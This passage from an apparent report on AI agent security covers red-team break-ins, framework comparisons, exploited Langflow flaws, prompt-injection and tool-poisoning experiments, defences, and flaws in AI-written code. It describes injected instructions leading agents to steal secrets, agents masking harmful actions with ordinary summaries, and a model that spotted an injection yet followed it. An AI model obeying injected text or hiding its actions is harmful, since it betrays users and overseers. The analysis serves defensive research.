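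The first was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. An attacker could write a report containing instructions that the model would read but people wouldn't see on the page. The code was supposed to limit the damage by allowing only listed commands and banning their dangerous options. But two of the allowed commands had lesser-known features that could run other programs, and the team used these to take control of the container where the assistant ran. From there, the team could connect to outside machines and reach storage that held copies of other repositories.

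The second was a platform on which customers built their own chatbots. It was designed to run customers' Python code, so the weakness was in the isolation around that code. The container had unrestricted internet access and held internal certificates and service addresses. Files from earlier sessions also stayed in its storage, where another customer might find them.

The developers of the first system relied on defences that suited older software. They assumed that a person who tagged a bug report for the assistant had consented to everything it would do. Their monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside, but the assistant's commands came from a trusted internal service, so they raised no alarm.

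Eykholt and colleagues conclude that proprietary agents have weaknesses similar to those in open-source frameworks. Two tests are enough to show that formal review doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes, but too few to show how common the mistakes are. The team had the first assistant's source code, which sped up the work, and did not test a conventional application for comparison.

### Too many features, or immature code?

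An agent may be easy to attack because it can do so much, or because its developers wrote it in a hurry. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for separating these causes in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They compare an agent to an operating system, which has to run programs for untrusted users while keeping them out of each other's data. They tried 16 attacks on four agents that do broadly similar jobs.

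| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Blocked | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten for security, with fewer features | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Core of under 6,000 lines | 7 | 8 | 1 |

IronClaw was open to nine fewer attacks than OpenClaw. Four did not apply, largely because IronClaw lacks the relevant features, and its defences blocked the other five. NemoClaw shows more clearly that some attacks can be blocked without removing features, because it runs OpenClaw's code unchanged and still blocks five.

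Pirch and colleagues blame both OpenClaw's features and the immaturity of its code. As an example of immaturity, they cite OpenClaw's security audit, which looks for calls to eval, a function that runs text as code, but misses any call whose parentheses are not on the same line.

Two attacks worked on every agent. One let a user read another user's conversations, and the other let an attacker send messages to people they chose. None of the four projects had built defences against either, although operating systems have kept users' data apart for decades.

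The researchers turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox, as its documentation recommends, whereas OpenClaw runs without one by default, so Nanobot's result isn't fair evidence that small programs are safer. They also counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, and they tested only a selection of 16 attacks, so the scores don't measure the rate of real break-ins.

### AI's share of Python advisories

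Agent software seems to account for a growing share of newly reported flaws in Python packages. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa's analysis for the security company Safety, covers the 1,352 advisories for PyPI packages that GitHub's staff reviewed and published in the GitHub Advisory Database in the first half of 2026. AI tools accounted for 16% of January's advisories and 34% of June's.

One agent framework, PraisonAI, had 120 of the 347 AI advisories, including 38 published on a single day. Excluding it lowers AI's share over the six months from 26% to 18%. Costa found that the other AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects.

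That is a rise in the number of AI disclosures, though, and Costa doesn't give their monthly share of all disclosures without PraisonAI. Google's monthly count of all disclosures also roughly doubled between January and August, so part of the AI increase would have happened anyway. The rest could come from more AI packages, worse code or more people searching for flaws, and it isn't possible to separate these causes using the database.

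GitHub rated 71% of the AI advisories high or critical, compared with 45% of the others. Roughly a third of the flaws in AI tools were missing permission checks or logins, whereas web frameworks more often had flaws in how they displayed data. In PraisonAI, a command-line option for connecting an MCP server passed its text straight to a program that would run it.

Counting only CVEs would understate AI flaws more than other flaws, because one in five AI advisories had no CVE, compared with one in ten of the rest. Safety sells a database that includes flaws without CVEs, so it has an interest in this finding, but anyone can check the underlying records.

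### Do frameworks follow the size pattern?

In Costa's figures, advisories are unevenly distributed across projects, as one would expect from studies of conventional software. PraisonAI and open-webui, a chat interface for language models, together had 198 of the 347 AI advisories, or 57%. The whole LangChain family had only six, fewer than Django, a mature web framework, which had 16.

Costa doesn't report the size of each project, which is needed to calculate advisories per thousand lines. But the advisory counts are enough to calculate how large each project would have to be to match Django's density.

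| Project | Advisories, January to June 2026 | Size needed to match Django's density |
|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | 120 | 7.5 times Django |
| open-webui | 78 | 4.9 times Django |
| Django | 16 | – |
| LangChain family | 6 | 0.4 times Django |

PraisonAI had more advisories per line of code than Django if it has less than 7.5 times as much code, which seems likely. LangChain had more per line than Django only if it has less than about two-fifths as much code as Django. Agent frameworks therefore differ so much that an average for the group would be a poor guide to the one a company has chosen.

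Even with exact line counts, the comparison could not show which project has more flaws left. People have been finding and fixing Django's flaws for about twenty years, whereas PraisonAI's advisories came in bursts that look like the result of a systematic audit. Open-webui shows how much scrutiny can affect the number of advisories. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found three for it up to June 2025, and Costa found 78 in the first half of 2026. The two counts used somewhat different records, but the program is very unlikely to have become 26 times less secure.

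How often developers change a project may be a better guide, as it was for conventional software. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues count the recorded code changes for 13 AI projects that had at least one advisory. The rank correlation between changes and advisories is 0.75. For example, the model-running software vLLM had 7,910 changes and 18 advisories, while the chat program NextChat had 3,082 changes and one advisory. This is weak support, because the list omits projects without advisories, and a popular project attracts both more contributors and more people looking for flaws.

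### What attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue only after it has evidence that attackers have used the flaw. At least five entries are for Langflow. SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list* reported the first in May 2025, when attackers were already using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners.

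The other four followed between March and August 2026. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) described the March flaw, which let anyone submit Python code for Langflow to run. VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* covered another, added in May. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reported that the flaw that let users run each other's workflows was added in July. In August, ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported the fifth, which again let attackers run code without logging in. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert, *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, warned that this fifth flaw affected Langflow's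 default settings.

In September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another Langflow flaw. In November, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered a new version of Langflow that fixed two more critical flaws.

Attackers have exploited flaws in other AI products too. In September CISA updated its list of exploited flaws to include one in LiteLLM, the gateway that connects programs to many models (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). In November it added one in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. AI agents had exploited that flaw before a fix was available, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

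These are a small part of the flaws researchers have disclosed. Expel counts 121 CVEs for Langflow, so the five in CISA's catalogue are about 4% of them. Expel found "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of CVEs, or roughly 50, across all the AI products it tracks. That evidence includes published demonstrations and predictions of future attacks, so the share with confirmed attacks must be lower. Expel's totals are rough, since the same article gives LangChain 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another.

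AI products make up a small part of known exploitation. According to VulnCheck figures reported by Poireault, content management systems, which people use to run websites, accounted for 163 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, a third of the total. Network devices accounted for 68, and VulnCheck described AI products as only an emerging target. Both lists omit undetected attacks, and the IBM tests suggest that conventional monitoring can miss an agent that someone else controls.

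An attacker can exploit any of Langflow's five catalogued flaws without tricking a model. According to Expel, each flaw is in a feature that runs code or a workflow without properly checking who is making the request. Keeping Langflow off the public internet would have stopped outsiders from connecting to those features directly, but it would not have been enough to stop attacks using the flaw added to the catalogue in May 2026, which let a malicious web page take over the session of any logged-in employee who opened it.

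## When does text that a model reads become a way in?

Text that a model reads becomes a way in when an outsider can write it and the model can do something the outsider isn't allowed to do. The Langflow flaws were coding mistakes that developers can correct, but prompt injection can succeed even when the code has no mistakes.

### One stream of text

A hidden sentence in an email can get the agent to refund all of a customer's past orders even when every component works as designed. The wrapper confirms that the orders exist, the payment service accepts the shop's credential, and no line of code is faulty.

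Older software avoids the equivalent problem by keeping commands and data apart. A database can receive a query and a customer's name separately, so a name that contains a database command is still treated only as a name. A language model, however, receives the shop's standing instructions, the old tickets and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and has to work out which parts to act on. Developers can put markers around the email, and AI companies can train models to give the shop's instructions priority. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but they don't rule it out.

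The model also acts with the shop's authority, which the customer doesn't have. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because an outsider gets it to misuse authority someone else gave it. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an untrusted code generator, whose output other software must check before acting on it.

### Why lines of code predict this poorly

The number of ordinary bugs in a program tends to rise with its length, but exposure to prompt injection depends on who can write to the model and what the model can do. If the shop's agent reads only order forms with fixed fields, connecting it to the support mailbox might take ten lines of code, and anyone with an email address could then send it instructions. Doubling the length of the PDF reader's code would leave more room for ordinary bugs, but the model would still receive text from PDFs as it did before.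 Replacing the model might change one line of configuration, but in one experiment described below, attacks succeeded more than a hundred times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant.

Across different products, size may still correlate with exposure, because larger agents usually have more connectors and tools. But a developer can count those directly instead of using size to estimate exposure.

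### Counting the paths

A simple count multiplies the sources an outsider can write to by the tools that could do harm:

paths = untrusted sources × sensitive tools

The help-desk agent reads customers' emails, their PDF attachments and old tickets. It can search customer records, issue refunds, send email and write to its memory. With three sources and four tools, there are 12 paths. If the shop adds a web chat as a fourth source, there are 16. Unlike privilege-escalation distance, this count rises with every added source or tool.

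Dividing the work between agents can lower the number of paths. If one agent reads all three original sources but can only search customer records, and a second agent has the other three tools but reads none of the sources, three paths remain, one from each source to the search tool.

However, the first agent still has to tell the second what the customer wants. If it does so in free text, an instruction in an email can pass through the first agent to the second. Each of the three sources then has an indirect path to each of the second agent's three tools, which brings the total back to 12. To close those paths, the shop could allow the first agent to pass on only an order number and a complaint type from a fixed list. An attacker might still get the first agent to choose the wrong order, but couldn't use it to send written instructions to the second.

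The basic count ignores these paths between agents, which researchers have tested less than direct ones. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that most of the experimental evidence came from single agents. The count also ignores how often each path works and how much damage it allows. A path that works once in 1,000 attempts counts the same as one that works every time, and a path to a refund counts the same as a path to a misleading note. The count is most useful for comparing two designs that use the same model for the same job.

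### Malicious tool descriptions

Tools can be untrusted sources too. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool it offers, and the model reads these descriptions before deciding which tools to use. An injection in a description can therefore reach the model even if the agent never calls that tool.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) is the largest comparison of how frameworks handle tool poisoning. The researchers tested 18 models in 11 agent frameworks and through a direct connection with no framework. Each agent had an ordinary task and two MCP servers, one with five legitimate tools for handling files and web requests, and one that carried the attack. The researchers planted a file containing a secret and set up a monitoring server to stand in for the attacker's website. They used 45 attack scenarios, which made 9,720 combinations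 of model, setup and scenario, of which 9,215 gave a usable result.

Shaikh and Montaruli report that 2,113 attacks succeeded, or 22.9%. They also separate those successes by how far each attack demonstrably got.

| Strongest evidence of success | Combinations | Share of usable results |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a tool call that the attacker wanted | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's website, without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
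| The secret reached the attacker's website | 255 | 2.8% |

The true theft rate would probably be above 2.8%. In 1,067 of the combinations in the first row, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools. The researchers had built these tools to record the call and send nothing further, but a real attacker's server could have kept whatever the call contained. Another 290 combinations were only attempts to read a planted file, with no step to send it anywhere.

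The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of combinations with Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten combinations, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions.

Most of the frameworks made little difference on average. Eight of them had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, compared with 25.3% for the direct connection. The frameworks contain thousands of lines of code, so this is good evidence against predicting exposure from code size.

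The other three frameworks differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence. Attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time on Pydantic AI, which refuses to load two tools with the same name and so blocked some attacks that relied on copying a name. The success rate was 4.6% on AG2, because it rarely completed the outgoing call even when the model requested it. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, at 34.4%. The choice of framework can also matter for a particular model. With Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the direct connection and the eight frameworks that had similar averages.

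Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already need to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework tells users to treat such servers as trusted.

Microsoft's argument has some force for the malicious servers in the experiment, which ran on the same machine as the agent. A hostile program there might have read the secret file without fooling a model. The argument is weaker for a server on the internet, which can't open the shop's files itself. If its description gets the agent to send those files, the attacker gains access they didn't already have.

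### When a model agrees but the attack fails

Many tests count an attack as successful once the model agrees to it. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) ran 13 attacks on five models in two frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI. The agents refused 41.5% of the 130 tests. The other 58.5% weren't necessarily break-ins, because the researchers counted an attempt as a success even if a safeguard outside the model later stopped it. In one case, an agent ran code to reach a Google Cloud service that didn't exist in the test environment.

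Seven of the 13 attacks were only requests for information about the system itself, such as the names of its agents and tools. Only one used an instruction hidden in content that the agent fetched. That attack is the closest match to a malicious email at the help desk, and it worked in 3 of 10 tests.

The refusal rate was 52.3% in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. Nguyen and Husain think AutoGen did better because its agents must explicitly decide to hand a task to one another, which gives them more chances to refuse. That is plausible, but they ran each test once and did not isolate the effect of this feature. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

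Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded what the model did separately from what the software around it did. Han ran 900 attacks on combinations of three agent programs and five models. In each attack, another agent sent a task meant to steal planted files.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part and then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
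| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack took effect | 243 | 27.0% |

The model complied fully in 325 cases, and the software stopped about a quarter of those. Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so 27% is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general.

Models refused 46% of attacks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 35% in OpenClaw, another agent program, so Claude Code would look safer if a test counted only refusals. But attacks took effect in 45% of the Claude Code runs and 24% of the OpenClaw runs. In OpenClaw, the model more often stopped partway or the software blocked the action.

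### How often current models give way

In recent tests, attack success rates ranged from zero to above 95%. Much of the difference comes from how many attempts the attacker had and whether they could learn from failures.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. It first used fixed injections, then let an automated attacker revise each one up to 64 times in response to what the agent did. The last two columns separate the revised attacks meant to change the agent's answer from those meant to change something in the application.

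| Model | Fixed attack | Revised attack | Revised, to change an answer | Revised, to change the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 against fixed attacks, but it was about three times as vulnerable to an attacker who could adapt. These results suggest that a well-defended model at the help desk would be considerably easier to trick into giving a wrong answer than into issuing a refund.

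An injection is also harder to resist when it resembles the agent's real task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo, a common set of agent tests. Attacks aimed at a fixed goal succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time on the first attempt. Attacks aimed at an incorrect result close to the user's request succeeded 13.7% of the time on the first attempt and 32.4% within three attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, those rates were lower, at 3.4% and 7.5%. When the nearby goal was harmful rather than just incorrect, the first-attempt rates fell to 2.1% for Sol and 1.4% for Opus 5. An email that changes which order the agent refunds may therefore be more dangerous than one that demands the whole customer database.

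*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed in most scenarios, an attacker had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

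Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But the figures are average success rates across attempts by beginners as well as experts, and an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 emails.

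In practice, attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working in a graphical interface. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached 79% after eight. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly in some situations but fail many times in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so a success rate for the model alone is a poor guide to the risk in a particular deployment.

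AI companies report low attack success rates for their newer models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were typical, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% when the user types the attack and 3.77% when it is hidden in emails, web pages or other content. Newer models seem to be improving further, since OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust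 than Sol.

An injection can disrupt an agent's ordinary work even when the attack fails. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, well below the 19.6% average. But the model properly completed only 52.6% of its ordinary tasks when the content contained an injection, down from 75.0%.

### Limiting what injected text can do

Some defences aim to make injections fail more often. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports tests in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with an older set and 1.4% with a newer one. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, safeguards only lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Baek and colleagues found that few studies test defences against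 attackers who adapt, which means that many published figures may be too favourable.

Defences of this kind also block some legitimate use. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for suspicious wording in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but it also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of the nine merely mentioned another tool by name, as good documentation often does. At that rate, a company with 40 harmless tools would have to review about three of them by hand.

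Other defences limit the damage from injections that work. The simplest is to narrow the agent's permissions. Besides limiting refunds to the original card and the price paid, the shop's wrapper could refund only orders placed by the email's verified sender, and each order only once. Because ordinary code enforces these rules, nothing in the email can change them. The most a customer could gain is a refund on something they bought, which they could also have obtained by lying to an employee at the old help desk. But someone who has lost the card or received the kettle as a gift would now need an employee's help. In Han's experiment, controls outside the model, such as lists of permitted commands and protected files, blocked the 82 attacks in the third row of the table.

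Developers can also separate data from control. A mild way to do this is to label untrusted content before the model reads it. The third agent program in Han's experiment, hermes, warned the model that the sender was untrusted, and attacks took effect in only 12% of its runs. The three programs differ in other ways, but Han also varied only the labels and found that they markedly helped the models recognize malicious content.

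In a stricter version, no model that has read the email decides what to do next. At the help desk, fixed code would always look up the order, ask the model to choose a complaint type from a list, and then either issue a refund or pass the case to an employee. The model could choose the wrong type, but it couldn't add a step. This design is less flexible, because the agent can't help with a request the developers didn't plan for, such as combining two orders in one parcel.

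Isolation limits how far an injection can spread. The shop could start a new session for each customer, give it only that customer's tickets, and block network connections the job doesn't need. An instruction in one person's email then couldn't reach another person's records. But the agent also couldn't notice that twenty customers had received kettles from the same faulty batch. AG2's low success rate shows that limits on execution can stop an attack after the model has complied. But Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each framework completed ordinary tasks, so some of that protection may have come from the agent being less able to act.

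Finally, the shop could ask an employee to confirm important actions. If the agent proposes 200 refunds a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes an hour and forty minutes. Confirming only refunds above a certain amount would take less time but would let small thefts through. The employee also needs reliable information. In many of the successful attacks in Dziemian's competition, the agent did something harmful and then gave its user an ordinary-looking summary. The confirmation screen should therefore take the order, amount and card from the shop's own records, not from the agent's explanation.

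### A weakness without a patch

Prompt injection probably can't be eliminated. OpenAI has acknowledged that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5.

An agent's input is hard to filter because the agent has to act on what it reads to be useful. When a customer with a broken kettle writes "please refund order 4417", the shop wants the agent to consider the instruction. A dishonest customer whose kettle works can write the same sentence, and no filter can tell the two requests apart from the wording. Shaikh and Montaruli make a similar argument about tool descriptions, and cite theoretical work that they describe as an impossibility result for agents.

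They also warn that models may become more vulnerable as they get better at following instructions, though their own results are mixed. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the newer Anthropic models they tested and 12.5% to 14.5% of the time against the older ones. For Mistral's large models, the rate roughly doubled from one generation to the next, from 21.6% to 43.7%. Progress evidently depends on what each company trains for, and attacks may still sometimes succeed against a resistant model.

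All of this is compatible with the case for design. Dehghantanha advises developers to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to put the protection in the software around it. The refund wrapper's limits work equally well whether the model follows such instructions once in a thousand emails or every time, so the shop's losses can be limited even if the model's weakness can't be fixed.

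Design can protect an agent better when its job is narrow. Refunds, for example, have clear rules that code can enforce. A personal agent such as OpenClaw has a broad job, so almost any limit removes something the owner wanted. Its safety depends much more on how often the model resists malicious instructions in the text it reads.

Even at the help desk, permissions can't ensure that a reply is true. An injection in an old ticket might lead the agent to give the next customer a false returns address while using only the tools it is allowed to use. The shop could fill in addresses and payment details from its own records and let the model write only the surrounding text. That would protect the details most useful to a thief, but the rest of the reply could still be wrong.

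## Is AI-written code more vulnerable than human-written code?

An AI model that writes a program's code can make the program less secure even if the model isn't part of it. Whether AI-written code is more vulnerable than human-written code depends partly on the measure used. Security tests measure the share of code samples with a flaw, and studies of real projects measure flaws per thousand lines. Neither measures the total number of flaws developers ship, which also depends on how much code they produce.

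Code that developers accept from an agent with little review seems to have more flaws per line than code they write themselves, but code they write together with an agent seems roughly as secure as their own. This answer is tentative because the studies of current agents compare different people writing different programs.

### Scores on security tests

Two early studies found security problems with AI coding assistants that are now many generations old. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code that a programmer had started. They wrote prompts around known types of weakness, and about 40% of the completions were vulnerable, as Deng, Fan and Meng report in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). In a 2022 experiment, Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code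 and more confident that it was secure, according to Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues in *SWE-chat* (2026).

The security company Veracode has since tested more than 100 models. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) gives their average pass rate as 56%, barely above the previous year's 55%. The best models have made some progress. GPT-5.5 led the summer results with 68%, while six of the eleven models in that round scored between 50% and 53%. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 had taken the lead.

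Two recent tests of coding agents give very different impressions.

| Test | Agent and model | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

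In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 of 450 tasks, but only 113 of those solutions were secure. Sonnet 5.5 failed on security far less often in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which ran five sessions on each of 48 tasks. The models differ, but most of a gap this wide almost certainly comes from the choice of tasks and what each test counts as secure.

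A score on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent makes mistakes in everyday work. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, about 72% of Fable 5's working solutions were insecure. If one in twenty of a developer's tasks were as security-sensitive as those in the benchmark, and the rest carried no security risk, about 3.6% of Fable 5's working solutions for that developer would be insecure.

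The tests are even less useful for comparing agents with people. SusVibes, the test that *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced, takes each task from a feature that a human developer wrote insecurely and someone later patched, so the original developers would score zero. Neither zero nor a perfect score represents an average programmer, and an agent that got half the tasks right could not be called more or less careful than one. The task descriptions also leave out the security concern, because people who vibe code usually don't know about it.

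The rates are lower outside security tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that carried signs of AI authorship. About 12% had at least one detectable weakness. Most files in a project have nothing to do with logins or payments, so one would expect a lower rate than on a security test. The paper gives no figure for human-written files.

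### An audit of 200 vibe-coded applications

Deng and colleagues looked for programs that AI had written almost entirely. They searched GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable (a platform that builds applications from descriptions), and found 74,800 repositories. They kept the 9,041 applications that were reasonably complete, began with an AI-authored commit (a saved set of changes), and had at least 90% of both their commits and their lines written by AI. The median application had 8,254 lines of code, with just over eight days between its first and last commits.

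Nearly all of these were web applications, and 984 of them were live on the internet. The researchers chose 200 of the 984 at random and had AI agents audit each one four times, using two agents and two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, and merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate flaws. Another agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach each flaw and tried harmless probes against the live sites, which narrowed the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently examined each remaining flaw and kept it only if both considered it exploitable.

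The 200 applications had 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities. At least one appeared in 182 applications (91%), and the median among those was six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. These findings deserve more weight than scanner warnings because people confirmed that an outsider could exploit each flaw in the deployed application.

The most common problem was a missing or faulty access check, which affected 64% of the applications. More than half of the flaws (658) broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned. For example, someone who asks for a help-desk function that refunds an order may not think to add that it should refund each order only once. An agent could ask about such rules, but in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

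Another 50 flaws came from work that the agent had put off and nobody finished. For example, one login page accepted an email address without checking a password. The agent had written in a comment that it would add the check once the database had a password field.

The audit also shows how flaws vary with program size.

| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per thousand lines |
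|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |
| All | 200 | 5.93 | 0.41 |

Larger applications have more vulnerabilities but fewer per line, as the model V = aS^b predicts when b is below 1. The table is enough for a rough estimate of b. Dividing vulnerabilities per application by vulnerabilities per thousand lines gives an average size of about 2,510 lines for the smallest group and 56,300 for the largest. So

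b = log(12.38 / 2.13) / log(56.3 / 2.51) ≈ 0.57

With this exponent, an application twice as large as another would have about 1.5 times as many vulnerabilities. The exponent is lower than the 0.75 that Ruohonen and colleagues estimated for scanner warnings in Python packages.

The estimate depends heavily on the largest group. Between neighbouring groups in the table, b falls from 0.75 to 0.62 to 0.44, whereas a single curve of this form would give the same value each time. b may fall because auditors miss a larger share of the vulnerabilities in large programs. If b were 0.75 throughout, the largest applications would average about 22 vulnerabilities, and the audit would have missed nearly half of them. Alternatively, large applications may contain more repetitive code, such as page layouts, with little to attack.

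Deng and colleagues checked how much their method missed. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found no flaws it had missed. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application with deliberate flaws. These checks make it less likely that the audit missed half the flaws in large programs. But 20 applications is a small sample for judging the largest group, and human auditors may also overlook more as programs grow.

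A bigger gap is that the study has no control group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the applications they sampled, and they cite a reference figure of 3.74% from OWASP, which publishes web security guidance. They warn against comparing the two figures directly because the scope and methods differ so much. Four AI audits and manual checking would probably find flaws in many small human-written websites too.

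The right control group is also unclear. An experienced web developer would probably have remembered the password check, but many vibe coders couldn't have built the application at all. Without AI, they might have used an established product, which may well be more secure than the AI-written application. They might also have gone without, in which case all the application's flaws are additional.

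### Flaws per line in working projects

Baumann and colleagues compare AI-written code with human-written code, using data from developers who installed a tool from the company Entire.io. The tool logs sessions with coding agents and records who wrote each line. By September 2026, the dataset included almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. The researchers ran Semgrep, an automatic scanner, on each project before and after every commit and counted the warnings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit changed.

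| Who wrote the code | New warnings per thousand lines | Fixed warnings per thousand lines | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Agent, more than 99% of lines | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many warnings per line as human-only commits, and about three times as many as collaborative ones. After subtracting the warnings that commits fixed, collaborative commits did as well as human-only ones. Collaborative code is much closer to human-only code than it would be if AI authorship were the whole problem, which suggests that a developer's attention makes a large difference.

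The type of work could also explain this, however. Developers may be more likely to hand a job over completely when it involves a throwaway tool, a new project, or part of a program they don't understand. A new web application offers more chances for a security warning than a change to an old one, whoever writes it.

The overall rate in the same data is 0.13 new warnings per thousand lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the commits, vibe-coded commits made up less than 6% of the added lines, even allowing for rounding, although 41% of sessions were vibe coding. In that case, some human-only commits must be enormous. People sometimes add tens of thousands of lines at once when they import data or copy in someone else's library, and such files could pull the human-only rate below the rate for code people actually type.

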